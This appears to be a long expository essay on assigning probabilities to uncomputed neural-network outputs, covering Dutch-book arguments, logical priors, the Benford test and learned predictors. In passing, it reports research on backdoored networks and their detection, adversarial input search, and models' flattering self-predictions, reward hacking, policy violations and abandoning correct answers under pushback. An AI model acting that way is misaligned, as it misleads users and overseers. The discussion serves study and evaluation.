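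Giving both sides the same computing time is a weaker restriction, and it doesn't protect her. Suppose she prices tickets on 1,000 unrelated outputs at 50 cents each, and each side has time for ten forward passes. She runs ten and corrects those prices. He runs ten others, trades only on those, and makes exactly $5. She loses despite having the same computing time because he can choose his bets after calculating.

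A workable version of the argument must therefore allow her to lose some bets to calculations she hasn't done. The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues requires that no efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits from her prices over time at limited risk. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) likewise models arbitrage, or riskless profit from mismatched prices, among traders with limited computing resources.

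A bettor should also consider whether the bookmaker already knows the output. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that he has run the network, and that otherwise he is equally likely to offer to buy or to sell. If y is positive, only an uninformed bookmaker would offer to sell, so the probability of that offer is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If y is 0, an informed bookmaker would also offer to sell, so the probability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, an offer to sell lowers the bettor's probability that y is positive from 0.75 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.15), or about 0.67. She should therefore pay at most 67 cents for a ticket that she had priced at 75.

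A network's owner will rarely face an actual bookmaker, but an attacker who wants the network to misbehave is in much the same position as one. If he has the weights, he can run millions of inputs and send the owner's system only the ones that produce the output he wants. The owner's probability for a randomly drawn input may be sound and still be a poor guide to the inputs the attacker picks.

### Rules that bind only as far as one has reasoned

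Besides limiting the bookmaker, one can repair the Dutch book argument by re-examining its definition of a sure loss. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber calls a person's probabilities coherent if no series of bets priced at those probabilities would lose her money in every possible state of the world. Whether her probabilities are coherent therefore depends on which states count as possible.

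In a paper printed directly after Savage's, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting as possible every state that the person has not ruled out. Before the owner does the arithmetic, she has ruled out neither a positive output nor an output of 0. Her 75-cent ticket wins in some of her possible states and loses in others, so she faces no sure loss. Finishing the sum rules out the states with a positive output, just as watching a coin land rules out heads or tails. His proposal comes close to limiting the bookmaker to her own calculations, since he can be sure of a profit only where she could have foreseen the loss.

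Under Hacking's proposal, as Dogramaci describes it in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, a person is required to give probability 1 to a logical truth only if she knows that it is one, and to add the probabilities of two claims only if she knows that they exclude each other. These requirements may be too weak, since someone who has never noticed that "y is positive" and "y is 0" exclude each other could give each a probability of 0.75. Dogramaci makes a similar objection to a related view of Robbie Williams, in which the possible states are the ways a person thinks the world might be. Dogramaci argues that if those ways are loose enough that a person need not be certain of all logical truths, the view no longer requires anything of anyone.

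Dogramaci builds on Hacking but adds rules about how probabilities should change. A person needn't start out certain of a theorem, but she should become certain once she knows it through a proof. Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring propose tying the axioms to what a person can infer with her limited resources. On a view like theirs, someone who can manage one line of reasoning must give the first two tickets the same price, while someone who can manage several must also give the third ticket that price.

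Haim Gaifman reached a similar position in 2004, in contrast to his 1982 framework with Marc Snir. In the 2004 work, a person assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, and those probabilities must respect only the logical connections she can prove using sentences in the set. If the owner's set contains the network's third equation and the sentences on the first two tickets, the prices of those tickets must match. The third price can differ until she adds the inequalities that connect "x2 is less than half of x1" to the rest. A drawback of this approach is that what counts as coherent varies with the problem she is working on, but the approach does describe how people with limited resources behave.

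Garber also lets the problem at hand determine which statements get probabilities. He contrasts two pictures of what a theory of probability is for. One is a scientific robot that has a probability for every sentence of an ideal language, and so must be certain about logic. The other is a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to her question. In the calculator, "A implies B" can be a single statement with no visible structure, like "it will rain", so it can have any probability.

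For a forward pass this works out neatly. Let A be the weights, the equations and the input, of which the owner is certain, and let B be "y is positive". Garber adds one rule to the axioms, so that the statement behaves like an implication:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

Under the rule, A and "A implies B" cannot both be true while B is false. She is certain of A, so P(B) is at least P("A implies B"), and likewise P(not-B) is at least P("A implies not-B"). She knows that the calculation will end and that exactly one of the two implications holds, so their probabilities add up to 1. P(B) and P(not-B) also add up to 1, so each must equal its minimum. Her probability that y is positive therefore equals her probability that the calculation would show it to be positive.

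Any number from 0 to 1 meets these conditions. Garber proves more generally that almost every statement of the form "A implies B" can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 without breaking the axioms or the added rule.

His aim was to explain cases like that of Einstein and Mercury's orbit, and such cases can come up with a network too. Suppose an analyst has proposed an account of how the network works, and last year's log records a strange output. The owner is certain of the log. She gives the account a probability of 0.4, and she also gives 0.4 to the claim that the account implies the strange output, which would take a long calculation to check. With the figures from Garber's worked example, her probabilities might be:

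| | Account implies the output | Account doesn't imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Account is right | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Account is wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the calculation shows that the implication holds, only the first column remains. Ordinary conditionalization then raises her probability for the account to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, without any new observation of the network.

Garber compares this with a simpler model based on evolving probability, Good's earlier name for dynamic probability. In that model, a person who discovers that a hypothesis about the network implies an output sets the probability of the output given the hypothesis to 1, then restores coherence as best she can. But there are too many ways to do that. If she had given 0.4 to the hypothesis and 0.3 to the hypothesis and the output together, she could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. And if the output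 is already in the log, she was already certain of it, so the model gives her no reason to change her probabilities.

Garber's method gives a unique answer only because the table already contained it. The axioms also allow a table with 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, and with that table the same discovery would have lowered her confidence in the account to 0.25. Garrabrant and colleagues have a similar complaint about proposals that suspend a rule of probability until someone proves the relevant implication. Such proposals allow uncertainty before the proof but give no way to decide how much.

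### Whether omniscience is the right ideal

Some philosophers, including David Christensen and Declan Smithies, would keep the axioms as they are. They hold that a perfectly rational person would be certain of every logical truth, a view Dogramaci describes in order to reject it. In an example of Christensen's, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she isn't confident that she is in danger. She has plainly reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake of this sort leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience. He compares this ideal to perfect chess, which no human can play, though people understand the sense in which Garry Kasparov falls short of it.

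A forward pass consists entirely of easy steps, each a multiplication or an addition, so this argument has an uncomfortable consequence. If failing to take an easy step is always a lapse, a network's owner who hasn't carried out all hundred billion steps has lapsed once for each step skipped.

Dogramaci replies that Kelly's mistake is serious because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci holds that people have no duty to draw conclusions that would only clutter their minds. They must believe a consequence of what they know if they care about it, or should, and if it is simple or they recognize that it follows. Dogramaci also holds that perfect rationality doesn't require unlimited speed or memory. A rule requiring people to calculate faster would describe an ideal calculator, and Dogramaci sees no more reason to call that rationality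 than to admire someone for counting jellybeans as fast as possible.

This excludes most logical truths, but perhaps not the network's output, which the owner cares about. If she therefore also ought to care about the intermediate sums, each of which follows simply from earlier ones, she would have to work through the whole forward pass under Harman's principle. The effort required excuses her from doing so.

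In 1967 Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person deciding makes good use of it, and philosophers have since applied the result to logical facts. Suppose that using a network earns $100 if its output on a certain input is 0 and loses $300 if the output is positive, and that the owner gives a positive output a probability of 0.2. Using the network unchecked is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 on average. Computing the output first, and using the network only if the output is 0, is worth 0.8 × 100 = $80 before subtracting the cost of the computation. The computation is therefore worth $60 to her, so she should run it if it costs ten cents but rely on her probability of 0.2 if it costs $1,000.

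This partly answers Savage's question about the cost of thinking, but it doesn't rule out a regress. Working out the $60 also took thought, and so would working out whether that thought was worthwhile. At some point she has to act on a figure she hasn't examined.

The ideal of omniscience can't help her choose that figure. Under that ideal, she should give "y is positive" a probability of 0 on the input (0.93, 0.47), but she can't know this without doing the calculation. She can't even move partway toward the ideal, because for all she knows the right value is 1. The ideal becomes useful once someone has finished the calculation, because they can then score her earlier guess against the correct 0 or 1.

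A popular defense of the probability axioms rests on a proof about accuracy. If someone's probabilities break the axioms, some coherent set of probabilities is closer to the truth in every logically possible world. Dogramaci answers that a belief can be provably accurate without being rational. Someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's last theorem would be accurate if she were certain of it, but she would have no good reason for her certainty.

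In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that computational complexity should help determine what counts as knowing something. He compares a very large known prime, written as a power of two minus one, with "the next prime after it". Both descriptions pick out exactly one number, but people say they know only the first, because a fast method exists for producing its digits, while nobody had such a method for the second.

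By this standard, the owner already knows each individual output of her network, because a forward pass is a fast method. She doesn't know the answer to a search question, because no known method is fast for every network. The standard sensibly distinguishes kinds of question, but it is less helpful for a single question. Complexity theory measures how running time grows with the size of the problem, and a single yes-or-no question has a fixed size. One of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it instantly, but she doesn't know which. A forward pass can also count as fast in complexity theory and still take longer than she has.

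### A price, a frequency or a weight of reasons

None of these rules determines the probability of a single uncomputed output. Two people can give "y is positive" probabilities of 0.75 and 0.2 and both follow the rules of Hacking, Garber and Gaifman. Saying that one of them has made the better judgment requires a view about what the probability measures.

On the betting view, a probability for an uncomputed output is the price that a gambler with limited computing power should accept for a bet on that output. MacFie models fair bets on unproven mathematical statements using probability and the theory of algorithms. He connects this model with the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of semi-rigorous proofs, and comments that a subjective element would remain. In 1993, Zeilberger imagined a future paper announcing that a famous conjecture was true with a probability above 0.99999 and that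 a budget of ten billion dollars would settle it. Stating the cost of certainty alongside the probability is good practice for networks too, so that readers can judge whether the uncertainty is worth removing.

A price is easy to act on, but it depends on what the other party to the bet might know. The owner's price fell from 75 cents to 67 when the seller might have run the network, although her evidence about the arithmetic had not changed. So a price reflects her view of the market as well as the calculation, unless she assumes that nobody has calculated more than she has.

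One can instead read the number as a frequency, so that "75 percent" means three-quarters of similar calculations have a positive result. One requirement Garrabrant and colleagues list for good reasoning is that a claim's probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true when nothing else bears on it. The 10 percent chance that a distant digit of pi is a 7 is such a rate.

The difficulty is in the word "similar". The input (0.93, 0.47) belongs to many classes, and the share of positive outputs varies a great deal from one to the next:

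| Class of inputs | Share with y positive |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1 | 31% |
| The same, with x1 positive | 62.5% |
| The same, with x1 and x2 both positive | 25% |
| Two-decimal inputs from (0.90, 0.40) to (0.99, 0.49) | 75% |
| (0.93, 0.47) alone | 0% |

Each class lies inside the one above it, yet the share rises and falls by large amounts. All five figures are correct frequencies. The last is the answer itself, so following the rule "use the narrowest class" requires doing the calculation.

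Narrower classes do help on average, even though the 75 percent is further from the truth here than the 25 percent. For inputs with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, a constant forecast of 25 percent has an average squared error of about 0.19, counting a positive output as 1 and any other as 0. Sorting these inputs by the first decimal digit of each number gives 100 smaller squares. In 90 of them, either all outputs are positive or none are, and in the other ten, 25 or 75 percent are positive. Using each square's share of positive outputs as the probability reduces the average squared error to about 0.02. The input on the ticket lies in one of the ten mixed squares.

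The share of positive outputs in a class is also a mathematical fact about the network, and for a large class the owner may be as uncertain about it as about the single output. In practice, she has only a count of positive outputs among the cases that someone has run.

A frequency doesn't help when a question has no obvious class of similar questions. The mathematician George Pólya, quoted at the start of Huang's *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020), observed that mathematicians have to guess a theorem before they can prove it, combining observations and following analogies as people do in any other field. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that this tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. Zhang's theorem is an argument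 that makes the conjecture look more likely without proving it, not a sample from a population of conjectures. A probability can measure how much support such arguments give.

This reading comes closest to what an owner who has studied the weights wants, because it lets a partial understanding of the network count. Its weakness is that it doesn't settle how much that understanding should change a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how far Zhang's bound should raise one's confidence, and probability theory has no ready answer. The philosopher Clark Glymour, who first raised the problem about Einstein, agreed in a passage Garber quotes that what matters is the discovery of a logical or structural connection between theory and evidence, but he thought degrees of belief were at best a by-product of that discovery. If he is right, a report on a network should describe the argument and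 treat the number attached to it as secondary, though someone deciding whether to use the network still needs the number.

For a remote digit of pi, all three readings give a probability of about one tenth that the digit is 7. Roughly a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s, no argument favors one digit over another, and ten cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on a 7, as long as nobody betting has computed the digit. This agreement may be why logical uncertainty looks simple when pi is the example.

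For a network's output, the readings can give different probabilities. Suppose a positive internal score makes a chatbot refuse a request, and the owner wants to know whether it will refuse a particular request about chemistry. In testing, it refused 900 of 1,000 chemistry requests, none of which contained a certain phrase that appears in this one. An analyst then finds from the weights that the phrase suppresses most of the units that raise the score, though other units might make up for it.

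The frequency of refusals among chemistry requests is still 0.9. The owner's degree of support for a refusal is lower, perhaps 0.4, if she thinks the suppression will probably prevent one. If nobody has run the request, her price for a $1 ticket on a refusal is also 40 cents. If a stranger offers to sell her the ticket, and she makes the same assumptions about him as about the bookmaker, her price falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 cents.

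A developer who reports "a 90 percent chance of refusal" may therefore be giving an accurate count. That figure is the right one for predicting how many of the next thousand ordinary chemistry requests the chatbot will refuse. But it leaves out the analyst's finding about the request in question, so the owner should ask which requests the developer counted and whether anyone has found a reason this one might differ.

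## Choosing a probability before the network is run

After deciding what her probability should measure, an owner still needs a first number, which she can revise as she calculates. She may get one from a symmetry in the problem, or from a class of similar networks or similar questions. Logicians have also proposed rules that assign a probability to every mathematical statement at once, and machine-learning researchers have trained models to predict how other networks behave. The starting points that take the least computation can be badly wrong even on the small network.

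### What a symmetry does and doesn't establish

Suppose each input of the small network is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The owner wants the probability that y is positive, which happens exactly when h1 is greater than h2. One hidden unit applies ReLU to x1 and the other applies it to 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2 follows the same bell curve as x1, so the two units look interchangeable. This makes h1 − h2 as likely to be positive as negative, which suggests a probability of 1/2.

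The exact value is 0.324. It depends only on angles, because this distribution is the same in every direction around the origin. The probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the origin is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees.

1. h1 is 0 on the half-plane where x1 is at or below zero, and h2 is 0 on the half-plane where 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2 is at or below zero.
2. The weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) point in directions 53.13 degrees apart, so the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of 180 − 53.13 = 126.87 degrees.
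3. Both units are off with probability 126.87/360, or 0.352, and then h1 − h2 is 0.
4. In the remaining 0.648, one unit is larger. Reflecting the plane in the line halfway between the two weight directions swaps h1 and h2 without changing the distribution, so each is larger with probability 0.324.

The symmetry makes "h1 is greater" and "h2 is greater" equally likely, but it doesn't rule out a tie. Ties are common in ReLU networks because every unit that is off outputs exactly 0. Splitting the probability evenly among the three cases gives 1/3, which is close only by luck. The probability that h1 is greater would be 0.375 if the weight directions were perpendicular and close to 0.25 if they were nearly identical. It is 1/2 only if the directions are opposite, because one unit is then always on.

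A symmetry also has to hold for the network's actual inputs and weights. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the reflection no longer maps the square onto itself, and h1 is larger 31 percent of the time while h2 is larger 34 percent of the time. If the weights of h2 were 0.9 and 1.2 instead, Gaussian inputs would turn both units off as often as before, but y would be positive only 26 percent of the time. Before relying on a symmetry, the owner should list every outcome and name the exact transformation that exchanges the ones she thinks are equally likely.

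### Random networks as a reference class

Another starting point is the behavior of random networks with the same architecture. Suppose all six weights of the small network are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered at zero, and the input is fixed at (0.93, 0.47). Each hidden sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so both units are off in a quarter of the draws. In the other three-quarters, reversing the signs of the two output weights reverses the sign of the final sum, so y is positive in half of those draws. The probability that y is positive is therefore 3/8, or 0.375, for every input except (0, 0).

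The 0.375 figure is an average over weights for a fixed input, but the owner has fixed weights and wants to predict either one output or an average over inputs. In a quarter of the draws, both output weights are negative and the network never gives a positive output. In another quarter, both are positive and the network gives a positive output on at least half of all Gaussian inputs. The owner can easily see the signs of her network's output weights, but 0.375 is the same whatever they are.

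Most theory of wide networks concerns the average over weights. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that in a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the output on a fixed input approaches a Gaussian distribution as the layer gets wider, because it is the sum of many small independent terms. Later work extended this to deep networks. Theorists prefer averaging over weights to averaging over inputs because they can assume the weights are independent, whereas real inputs, such as photographs and sentences, follow no convenient formula. The results help engineers choose starting weights for training, but they describe a network before its weights are drawn.

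In deep networks the two averages can differ even more. In a very wide ReLU network with ten hidden layers, independent random weights and a single output score, any given input gets a positive score in half of the draws of the weights. But two perpendicular inputs get scores with the same sign in about 84 percent of draws. ReLU never returns a negative number, so each layer makes the hidden numbers for different inputs more alike. A random network therefore tends to give the same sign on most inputs, and its share of positive scores is usually far from one half.

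Trained weights are even less like a random draw, because training starts from random weights and changes them according to the outputs they produce. A random classifier with ten labels is right about a tenth of the time, but a trained one should be right more often. Training also adjusts the layers to work together, so the terms that Neal's argument treats as independent become dependent. One way around this is to keep the actual weights and pass cumulants (numbers that summarize a distribution) through the layers. Another is to choose a better reference class, such as networks trained the same way from different random starts.

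### Priors over every mathematical sentence

Many questions have neither a useful symmetry nor an obvious class. A more ambitious idea is to choose one prior, a set of probabilities held before considering any evidence, for all the sentences of a formal language. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds one from random theories, where a theory is a set of sentences:

1. Start with the axioms one accepts. For a network, these could be the rules of arithmetic and the network's equations.
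2. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. Keep it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat forever. A sentence's probability is the chance that the theory eventually contains it.

The process eventually keeps every provable sentence, because a provable sentence never contradicts the theory, and it never keeps a refutable one. The prior is therefore coherent and, like every coherent set of probabilities for arithmetic, can't be computed. The third step is the obstacle, because no program can determine in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent.

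Demski's approximation searches for contradictions only up to a time limit. It draws sentences until either the sentence in question or its negation is added to the theory, records which one it was, clears the theory, raises the limit and starts again. The fraction of rounds in which the sentence is added approaches its probability under the prior. But while the limit is too short for the search to complete the forward pass, the weights have little effect on whether "y is positive" or its negation is added, and the result depends largely on which is shorter to write. An owner who stopped early would probably get a number near 1/2.

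Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, construct a prior by listing every sentence that is true in at least one mathematical structure of a suitable kind and choosing one such structure for each. The i-th structure gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the structures in which it is true.

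This gives every sentence on the list a probability above 0, which evidence can then raise. Hutter and colleagues use the philosophers' example of black ravens to show how a prior without this property can fail to learn from evidence, and the same problem would arise with a network's outputs. Suppose a prior treats each output as an independent fair coin toss. After a million positive outputs and no others, the next one still has a probability of 1/2 of being positive. If there are infinitely many inputs, "every output is positive" starts at probability 0 and stays there, however many positive outputs are seen. Under the prior of Hutter and colleagues, the probability of a general claim about the whole numbers, if it is on the list, approaches 1 as its instances are confirmed one after another.

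Each of the two proposals lacks a property that the other has. Hutter and colleagues left open how to approximate their prior, and according to Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction*, Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable approximation exists. Demski's prior has a computable approximation, but Demski concedes that the probability it gives a general claim doesn't approach 1 as more instances are confirmed.

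In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's process so that it draws random programs that each print a list of sentences, and keeps or discards each list as a whole. Stage n of their approximation draws 2^n programs and runs each for 2^n steps. They prove that if a fast program can list pairs of equivalent claims, the approximation eventually gives the two claims in each new pair nearly the same probability, even when the proofs of equivalence are far too long to find. In the bookmaker example, tickets on "y is positive" and "x2 is less than half of x1" would have similar prices for later inputs. The theorem doesn't specify how late, and at stage 50 the approximation would run about 10^15 programs for about 10^15 steps each.

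These priors also handle frequencies badly. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a failure that Paul Christiano noticed. The example has 10^100 numbered statements with no logical connection to one another, plus an axiom that exactly 90 percent of them are true. A sensible probability for any one of them is 0.9. But Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each statement it reaches. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, it has made a tenth of all the statements false, so it has to make the rest true. Statements with short descriptions tend to come up before that point, so the first statement on the list, like any other whose number has a short formula, gets a probability of about 0.5.

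If the statements were about a network's outputs, someone using this prior would bet at even odds that the first output is positive, even knowing that 90 percent of them are. Drawing programs instead of sentences isn't known to help with frequencies. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap, that this version also lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs.

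### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a minimum standard for any method of assigning probabilities quickly. The standard uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first term is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, which is so large that nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit.

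The powers of 3 obey Benford's law, which means that a fraction log10(2) of them, about 0.301, begin with 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k times that of 3, and the fractional parts of these logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leading digit is 1 when the fractional part is below log10(2). Six of the first 20 powers begin with 1. With no faster way to find the digit, 0.301 is the reasonable probability that the third term of the sequence begins with 1. A method passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, it gives probabilities that approach log10(2) as the sequence continues. The test assumes that the sequence follows Benford's law, which seems likely but is unproved.

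A program could pass by printing 0.30103, so Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues also define a general version of the test. It covers any infinite class of statements that a fast program can recognize, provided the true ones look like the results of a biased coin. A class is coin-like with probability p if, whenever a fast program picks out some of its statements, the share of true ones among the first m picked stays close to p, within a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√m. The margin is wider for longer programs, because there are more of them and some will pick out unusual groups by chance. A method passes if its probabilities approach p for every such class.

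Their algorithm passes by searching for the right reference class. To assign a probability to a statement, it does the following:

1. It considers every short, fast program that picks out a class containing the statement.
2. It counts how many statements in that class are already proved or refuted, and what share of them are true.
3. It tests each candidate probability against subclasses that other short programs pick out. A candidate scores badly if the share of true statements differs from it by more than chance would explain, or if only a complicated class supports it.
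4. It returns the candidate whose worst score is best.

The penalty for a wrong candidate grows with the number of settled cases. Before an adjustment for program length and a very slow-growing factor, the penalty is the gap between the candidate and the fraction of settled cases that are true, multiplied by the square root of the number of settled cases. If 30 percent of the settled cases are true, a candidate of 0.5 has a penalty of about 6 after 1,000 cases and 63 after 100,000. The proof that the algorithm passes uses this growth. In a coin-like class, the correct probability's score stays within a bound for every subclass, and any candidate that stays a fixed distance from that probability eventually exceeds the bound.

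Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain that a simple class that passes such tests is a good choice because a different one is unlikely to do better. This partly answers the difficulty in the previous section, where the input (0.93, 0.47) belonged to classes with very different shares of positive outputs. The class with both inputs between 0 and 1 has a share of 25 percent, but it fails the test because "x2 is less than half of x1" defines a subclass in which every output is positive. For a network this small, the search for a class would end with the output itself. Frequencies are the right basis for a probability only when the forward pass takes longer than the time limit allows and no shortcut is known.

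The algorithm is far too slow to use. For statement number 1,000, it may run up to 1,000^4 (a trillion) simulations, each with its own time limit. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, not for any particular statement. It also isn't designed to satisfy the probability axioms, which the priors over sentences satisfy in the limit. The method in *Logical Induction* later combined this kind of guarantee with satisfying the axioms in the limit, but it isn't practical either.

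### Predictors trained on other networks

A trained predictor also searches for useful classes, but it learns them from examples instead of trying every short program. One kind, called a metanetwork, takes the weights of another network as input. Researchers collect many trained networks, measure a property of each, such as its accuracy on test images, and train the metanetwork to predict that property for networks it hasn't seen.

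*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports the strongest results so far on fairly large networks. Its metanetworks treat a network as a graph, with a node for each hidden unit or similar component and an edge for each connection. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes neither what the network computes nor the metanetwork's prediction. Earlier designs processed every edge at every step, but this one does so only briefly before merging each layer into a single node. For a vision transformer (a kind of image classifier) with 21 million weights, merging reduces the graph from about 20 million edges to 123.

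The table gives R², the share of variation in accuracy that the predictions account for. The last column shows the best version of the new design.

| Networks | Simple statistics of each layer | Earlier graph design | Layers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million weights), a tenth of the training examples | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, all training examples | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
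| Vision transformers, 21 million weights | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformers of varied design, 2 to 48 million weights | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Even with an R² of 0.98, the typical error would be about 3 percentage points if accuracy varied across the population with a standard deviation of 20 points. More importantly, a metanetwork of this kind predicts only a network's overall accuracy, which the owner could also estimate by running a few thousand test images, and gives no probability for a single output.

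The approach is more valuable when she doesn't know which inputs to try. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks with each of three kinds of backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when an image contains a trigger. Their best metanetwork separated these from clean networks almost perfectly without being given the trigger. The earlier graph design did no better than guessing on two of the three kinds. But the metanetworks had trained on examples of the same attacks, so they may not detect new ones as well. Nobody has thousands of comparable frontier language models to train on, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say that networks with billions of weights remain difficult.

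Earlier versions of the same network can also be evidence. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts a network's final accuracy from its weights partway through training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses language models to forecast training runs. In one example, Claude Opus 5 forecast eight values for a very small language model from the model's settings, an excerpt of its code and its training curve so far. The average error was 0.045, compared with 0.58 when Claude saw only the curve and 1.24 for repeating the last value. All eight values fell inside Claude's 80 percent ranges, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this about one time in six if the errors were independent.

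Predicting behavior before training seems harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimates how fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, will change a model's behavior. In one task, its method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show an unintended behavior 23.2 percent of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4 percent. Two other methods, which inspected the keywords or the meaning of the training data, predicted 0. The 23.2 percent estimate was useful as a warning that the rate would rise, but it was much too low. On two other models, the method took between a tenth and about a quarter as long as fine-tuning.

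A predictor can also use what researchers know about a network's internal parts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies small models trained to classify strings of parentheses. The training examples fit two rules equally well. One rule requires only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, so a model's classification of it shows which rule the model has learned. Some models contained a certain kind of attention head, a component that controls which parts of the string affect one another. Those models usually applied the nesting rule to such strings. A predictor who finds one of these heads can therefore use models with that head as her reference class, which is better than using all models with the same training. She can do this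 before running the model on any string where the two rules disagree.

### Asking a language model about itself

One can also ask a language model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 model entries on nine evaluations of behavior. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

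| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
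| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models seem to have some information about how AI assistants behave, but very little about themselves in particular. They also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". When a high rate was harmful, models working from a description estimated a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in predicting themselves. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the model had partly learned to describe its earlier version.

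Other experiments are more favorable to self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models fine-tuned to predict their own responses did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same responses. The study's researchers concluded that the models had privileged access to their own internal states. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. For an owner who wants a probability, the source of the advantage matters less than its size, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost no advantage in predicting rates of behavior across many situations.

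Other models' measured behavior is the best starting point in the table, but its correlation of 0.53 is an average over very different evaluations. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and 0.83 for answering factual questions. It was −0.09 on one test of whether agents break the policies they are given, because the models differed too much to predict one model's behavior from the others'. For behavior of that kind, the owner needs measurements of her own model.

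## Revising the probability as calculations finish

Each time someone runs a network on another input, the result may be evidence about its outputs on inputs they haven't run. The simplest way to revise the probabilities of those outputs is to keep several prediction rules and give more weight to the ones that have predicted well.

### Two rules and ten outputs

Suppose one rule gives every output a 0.5 probability of being positive, and another gives every output 0.9. The owner weights them equally and runs ten inputs, and nine of the outputs are positive. The first rule gave this sequence a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The second gave it 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.0387. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that rule gave the sequence, so the odds now favor the second rule by about 39.7 to 1. Her probability that the next output is positive is the average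 of 0.9 and 0.5 under the updated weights, or about 0.89.

A positive output would raise her probability from 0.89 to 0.894, and an output of 0 would lower it to 0.855. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outputs, 0.89 and 0.11, these figures average 0.89, so she can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. If she ever does expect that, she should revise it immediately.

Neither rule accounts for which inputs she ran or in what order. In the small network from the first section, y is positive when x1 is positive and x2 is less than half of x1. Suppose she fixes x1 at 0.93 and increases x2 from 0.05 in steps of 0.05. The first nine outputs are positive, and the tenth, at x2 = 0.50, is 0. Both rules then give a probability of 0.89 that the output at x2 = 0.55 is positive, but it is 0, and so is every output after it. Three more zeros lower the probability to 0.60, but neither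 rule ever gives a probability below 0.5, however many zeros she sees.

If she had picked the ten inputs at random from a long list, the share of positive outputs would have been a fair estimate of the share in the rest of the list. When the inputs come in order, she needs a rule that uses the order. A third rule might give a probability of 0.9 that each output is of the same kind as the one before. If she had included this rule from the start with the same weight as the others, her probability would have been 0.61 after ten outputs and 0.24 after the eleventh. These probabilities are much better, but she would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

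### A market in unfinished calculations

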